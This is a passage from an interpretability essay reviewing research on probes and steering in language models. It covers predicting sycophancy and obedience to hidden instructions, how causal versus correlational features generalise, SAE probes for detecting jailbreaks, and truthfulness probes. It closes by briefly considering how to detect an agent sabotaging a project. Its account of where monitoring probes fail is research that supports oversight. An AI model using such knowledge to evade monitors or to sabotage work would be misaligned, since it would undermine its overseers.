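In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) appear to show the opposite, that a good predictor is a good tool for control. They studied four models that reason in writing before they answer, and six behaviours, including sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. After each sentence of a response, they had the model generate ten continuations and counted how many showed the behaviour. Linear probes trained on the activations at the end of each sentence predicted the likelier outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy.

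Probes trained only on finished answers were much worse at this, especially early in the reasoning. Kortukov and colleagues argue that ordinary steering vectors have the same weakness, because researchers usually compute them from text in which the behaviour has already happened. Such a vector may capture what the model has already written rather than what it is about to do.

To steer the model, they had it propose several versions of its next sentence and used a probe to pick the one that made the behaviour most or least likely. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this could lower the rate of short-sighted choices about rewards from 46.2% to 5.1% or raise it to 88.9%.

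The main advantage of choosing sentences over adding a mean difference was better text. The two methods controlled the DeepSeek model's behaviour about equally well when the mean difference was limited to strengths that spoiled fewer than 10% of the model's answers. But adding the mean difference made the text less predictable to a language model, a sign of lower quality, in 9 of 12 tests, while choosing sentences did so in 1 of 12. In gpt-oss-20b, the mean difference had a stronger effect on three behaviours and broke almost every answer for the other three. In QwQ-32B, the largest model, it usually had a stronger effect.

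These results don't contradict the predict/control discrepancy, because Kortukov and colleagues never added the predictive direction to the activations. Choosing between sentences requires only a signal that rises when the behaviour becomes more likely, and even unit C could provide that. Quality hardly drops, probably because the model proposes every sentence itself. Kortukov and colleagues would have to change predictive features directly to show that they are, as the paper says, a more natural target for intervention. Their results do show that a robust correlate can help to control a model as well as monitor it, though this requires generating several candidates for every sentence.

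### What a direction's failure shows

An explanation such as "the model refuses because it represents the request as harmful, along this direction" makes two claims, that the model uses a representation of harmfulness and that this representation lies along the given direction.

If an accurate probe for harmfulness fails to steer the model, the failure is evidence mainly against the claim about the probe's direction. The model may not use what the probe reads, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns. But in the two-coordinate example, the best probe steers poorly even though the model uses a coordinate that represents the concept. Before concluding that a model does not use a concept, researchers should at least try steering with the mean difference from the same examples, testing it on the same texts and at the same level of side effect. If that also fails at several layers, the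 evidence against the explanation is stronger, although self-repair could still be hiding the effect.

A direction can steer a model well but detect a concept poorly. In the two-coordinate example, the first coordinate completely determines the output, but it detects the concept with an AUROC of only 0.76, compared with 0.92 for the second. A correct explanation of the output would have to include the first coordinate, even though it is the worse detector. When the labels describe the input, poor detection is therefore only weak evidence that a direction is not a cause. It is stronger evidence when the labels record what the model did. If a direction normally produces a behaviour, its activation should differ between runs with and without that behaviour, but Unit D's does not.

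## Do causal features predict behaviour better on new kinds of input?

Probes on unit A and unit C are equally accurate on familiar inputs, but probes often fail on unfamiliar ones. Defenders of the mediation standard expect probes on causal features to fail less often. If they are right, even a developer who accepts the correlate standard and only wants to predict a behaviour should look for its causes.

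### Why a cause should keep predicting

Because a model's weights are fixed, the step from a mediator to the output works the same way on every input. In the four-unit network, y = max(A, B, D), so A = 1 guarantees a refusal (y = 1) in any language, including untested ones. C = 1 accompanies refusals only because A, B and C all copy z. If C starts responding to something else, such as medical vocabulary, C = 1 no longer guarantees a refusal.

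The guarantee works in only one direction. Suppose A stops copying z on Welsh requests but B still copies it. The network then refuses harmful Welsh requests even though A is 0. An alarm on A would never go off without a refusal, but it could miss refusals. To predict y on every possible input, we need all the units that can affect it, including D, which might become active on an input nobody has tried.

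Statisticians have a general version of this argument. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) assumes that there is a set of predictors $S$ whose relationship to the outcome $Y$ is the same in every environment $e$:

$$P_e(Y \mid X_S) = P(Y \mid X_S).$$

The complete set of direct causes has this property if nothing changes how $Y$ responds to them. Nastl and Hardt explain in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* that a predictor using all these causes has the lowest worst-case error when the other features can change by any amount. If the changes are mild, a predictor that also uses features that are only correlated with $Y$ can do better.

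Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on 16 tasks with tables of mostly personal data, such as predicting who has diabetes. In every task, predictors using all available features were more accurate than those using only likely causes, on both new and familiar groups. For example, high blood pressure can help predict diabetes, although it is more a consequence than a cause. They don't dispute the theory, but they doubt that real datasets of this kind meet its assumptions.

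Neural networks suit the argument better, because researchers can record every activation and the weights don't change. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports some evidence that causal effects are stable. When the researchers replaced the places and objects in sentences like the one about Mary and John, the effects of the main attention heads hardly changed, though the effects of single SAE features varied more. But the complete set of causes in a language model is enormous, and a researcher who picks out one variable may have missed a unit like B.

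### Five tasks with known mechanisms

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal variables predict when a model's answer is correct. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks:

- Names. Which of two names in a sentence appears only once?
- Prices. Does an item's price fall between two bounds?
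- Cities. Which country is a city in?
- Multiple choice. Which option answers an exam question?
- Harry Potter. Which book does a passage come from? (The model has instructions to pretend it doesn't know the series, so a correct response reveals nothing about it.)

For each task, they took a simple algorithm from earlier interpretability research. In the names task, the model works out whether the name that appears once came first or second, then retrieves the name in that position. They used distributed alignment search to find the part of the activations that holds this position, training it only on prompts the model answered correctly.

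They turned the variable into a prediction in two ways. The first, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions. Suppose the model answers a new prompt with the second name. The researchers copy its position variable into runs on prompts that the model is known to answer correctly, such as one where Mary comes first and is the right answer. If the new prompt's variable clearly holds "second", the model should now answer "John". The score is the share of these swaps that give the predicted answer:

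$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{output}_i = \text{predicted output}_i\big].$$

If nine out of ten swaps work, the score is 0.9, and the original answer is probably correct.

The second method, value probing, takes less computation. The researchers train a linear classifier to read "first" or "second" from the variable, again using only correctly answered prompts. The score is the probability the classifier assigns to the more likely value. A low score means the activation lies near the boundary between the two values or is unlike either.

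They compared these methods with ordinary confidence scores, based on the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, and with linear probes trained on correct and incorrect answers. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect how to solve the task. The table shows each method's AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones on the changed prompts. The confidence column gives the best of four versions in each row.

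| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at the last prompt token | Probe on the causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Names: reworded as a story | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Prices: different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Prices: typos | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Cities: Japanese template | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
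| Cities: unusual examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice: new option labels | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Multiple choice: distracting option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation averaged 0.862, while the best single confidence score averaged 0.723. Huang and colleagues report this difference as a 13.84% improvement, meaning percentage points. Choosing the best confidence score separately for each row, which a developer couldn't do in advance, raises the confidence average to 0.767, but counterfactual simulation is still about 9.5 points higher.

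Confidence did better on the longer Harry Potter passages and about as well on the relabelled multiple-choice questions. It also did slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the exam covers many subjects that share only the multiple-choice format, so the algorithm describes little of what the model does. Value probing was less reliable than counterfactual simulation, averaging 0.745 on the changed prompts.

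The two probe columns are the best test of whether causal features predict better, because they use the same method and differ only in location. For multiple choice and Harry Potter, the causal variable is at the last prompt token, so the two probes are almost identical. In the other three tasks, the probe on the causal variable averaged 0.81 on changed prompts, against 0.70 for the probe on the last prompt token. On prices and cities, the two had tied on ordinary prompts, so the advantage there appeared only when the inputs changed, as expected from the argument from fixed weights.

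The size of the change in inputs also mattered. In the cities task, the researchers put two examples from a single country before the question. Examples from Vietnam hardly affected the model's accuracy, and the best confidence score did as well as counterfactual simulation (both 0.93). With examples from Suriname, the model made many more mistakes, and the confidence score's performance fell to 0.74 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. This fits the theory that causes are most useful when the inputs change a lot.

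### Why readable features did not generalise

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to get similar robustness from SAE probes without working out the mechanism. They thought that a probe limited to a few SAE features would be less likely to learn accidental cues than a probe using the whole activation, but the results were disappointing.

They tested this on Gemma 2 9B by training probes to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. The test set came from different datasets and used jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on this set. Probes on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features did almost perfectly on prompts like those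 in the training data but clearly worse on the new ones.

Part of the problem is that SAEs lose information, and the loss apparently matters more on new kinds of input. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new ones.

The team's hope also depended on readable features being causes. Neither training an SAE nor selecting the features that best match the labels favours causes, so an SAE could represent C as cleanly as A. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt was easy to understand but had nothing to do with harm. It detected question marks, which separated the prompts because only the harmless data contained questions.

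The team noticed the problem because the feature was readable, and cleaned the data before comparing the probes. Cleaning the data probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found similar results with scarce data, unbalanced classes, incorrect labels and changed inputs. SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary probes on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement.

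Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* objects that most earlier tests involved little change in the data, which may have hidden the advantages of SAEs. This objection is weak against Smith and colleagues' test, which used new datasets and new jailbreaks. However, Rakuten's probes show that SAE features do sometimes transfer better.

These results are evidence against SAE probes but only weak evidence about causal features. The labels recorded whether the request was harmful, even if a jailbreak had made the model comply, so a feature that determined the model's response could have predicted the label poorly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that ablating SAE features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output much more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on. A useful next experiment would test whether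 a probe restricted to the shared features performs better on new kinds of input.

### Larger models judging their own code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, November 2026) applied Huang and colleagues' methods to Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. The researchers tried to predict when this verdict was right. They used distributed alignment search to find a six-dimensional part of the activations that controlled the verdict, then trained their predictors on one programming language and tested them on another.

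| Predictor (AUROC) | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Probe on the whole activation | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Value probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

On Qwen, the causal methods lost much less accuracy than the ordinary probe. The value probe beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. Probes on random six-dimensional parts of the activations did much worse, so the advantage didn't come from using fewer dimensions. On gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

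All the trained predictors failed when the inputs changed more. When Campos and colleagues trained them on programming puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, the predictors' scores for Qwen fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. The causal methods were also no better than the other methods at predicting whether the program itself was correct, which depends on more than the model's verdict.

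The argument from fixed weights helps to explain these failures. Under that argument, the same mediator value leads to the same output, whether or not that output is correct. A model can clearly represent "this program is correct" and be wrong. In some later layers of gpt-oss, swapping the variable changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but the value probe predicted errors no better than probes on random directions. In two earlier layers, the swaps worked only 54% to 64% of the time, but the value probe predicted errors better than the random probes did. Huang and colleagues had also found variables with strong causal effects that predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly.

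### Varied data as an alternative

Training on more varied data can make a probe robust without identifying a cause. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world or about fictional characters, usually worked on the others. But they did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together, including these changed answers, worked well on all of them.

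Ying and colleagues could explain almost all the differences in transfer ($R^2 = 0.98$) by comparing the directions of two probes, $w_A$ and $w_B$, using the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma w_B}}.$$

Ordinary cosine similarity, which ignores the covariance, explained only 56%. This supports the claim that a correlate's success depends on how activations vary together in the new data. Developers can't use this method to predict a failure in advance, because training the second probe requires labelled examples of the new kind of input.

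The direction that predicted truth most generally wasn't a good way to make the model truthful. In a smaller Llama model, steering along directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers on average, while steering along a general direction slightly reduced it. The test contained only factual questions, which may have favoured the specific directions. By contrast, *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports probe directions that both changed behaviour and transferred to new tasks.

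### How much researchers need to know first

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods depend on prior knowledge of the task, but argue that partial knowledge can be enough. They needed to know only the multiple-choice format to predict errors on exam questions, and Campos and colleagues assumed only that the model has some internal verdict. The researchers still had to know how each swap should affect the answer, and needed many examples where the model had answered correctly.

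Those requirements are much harder to meet for open-ended behaviour, such as an agent sabotaging a project over several days. Sabotage can take many forms, so it isn't clear which variable to look for or what should happen when someone copies it into another run. Neither group tested such behaviour. Huang and colleagues also didn't run counterfactual simulation on their largest model, with 70 billion parameters, because it required too much computation. For now, a developer who wants to detect sabotage would probably do better to train a probe on the most varied examples available, and to use causal methods for narrower tasks whose mechanism is at least partly known.
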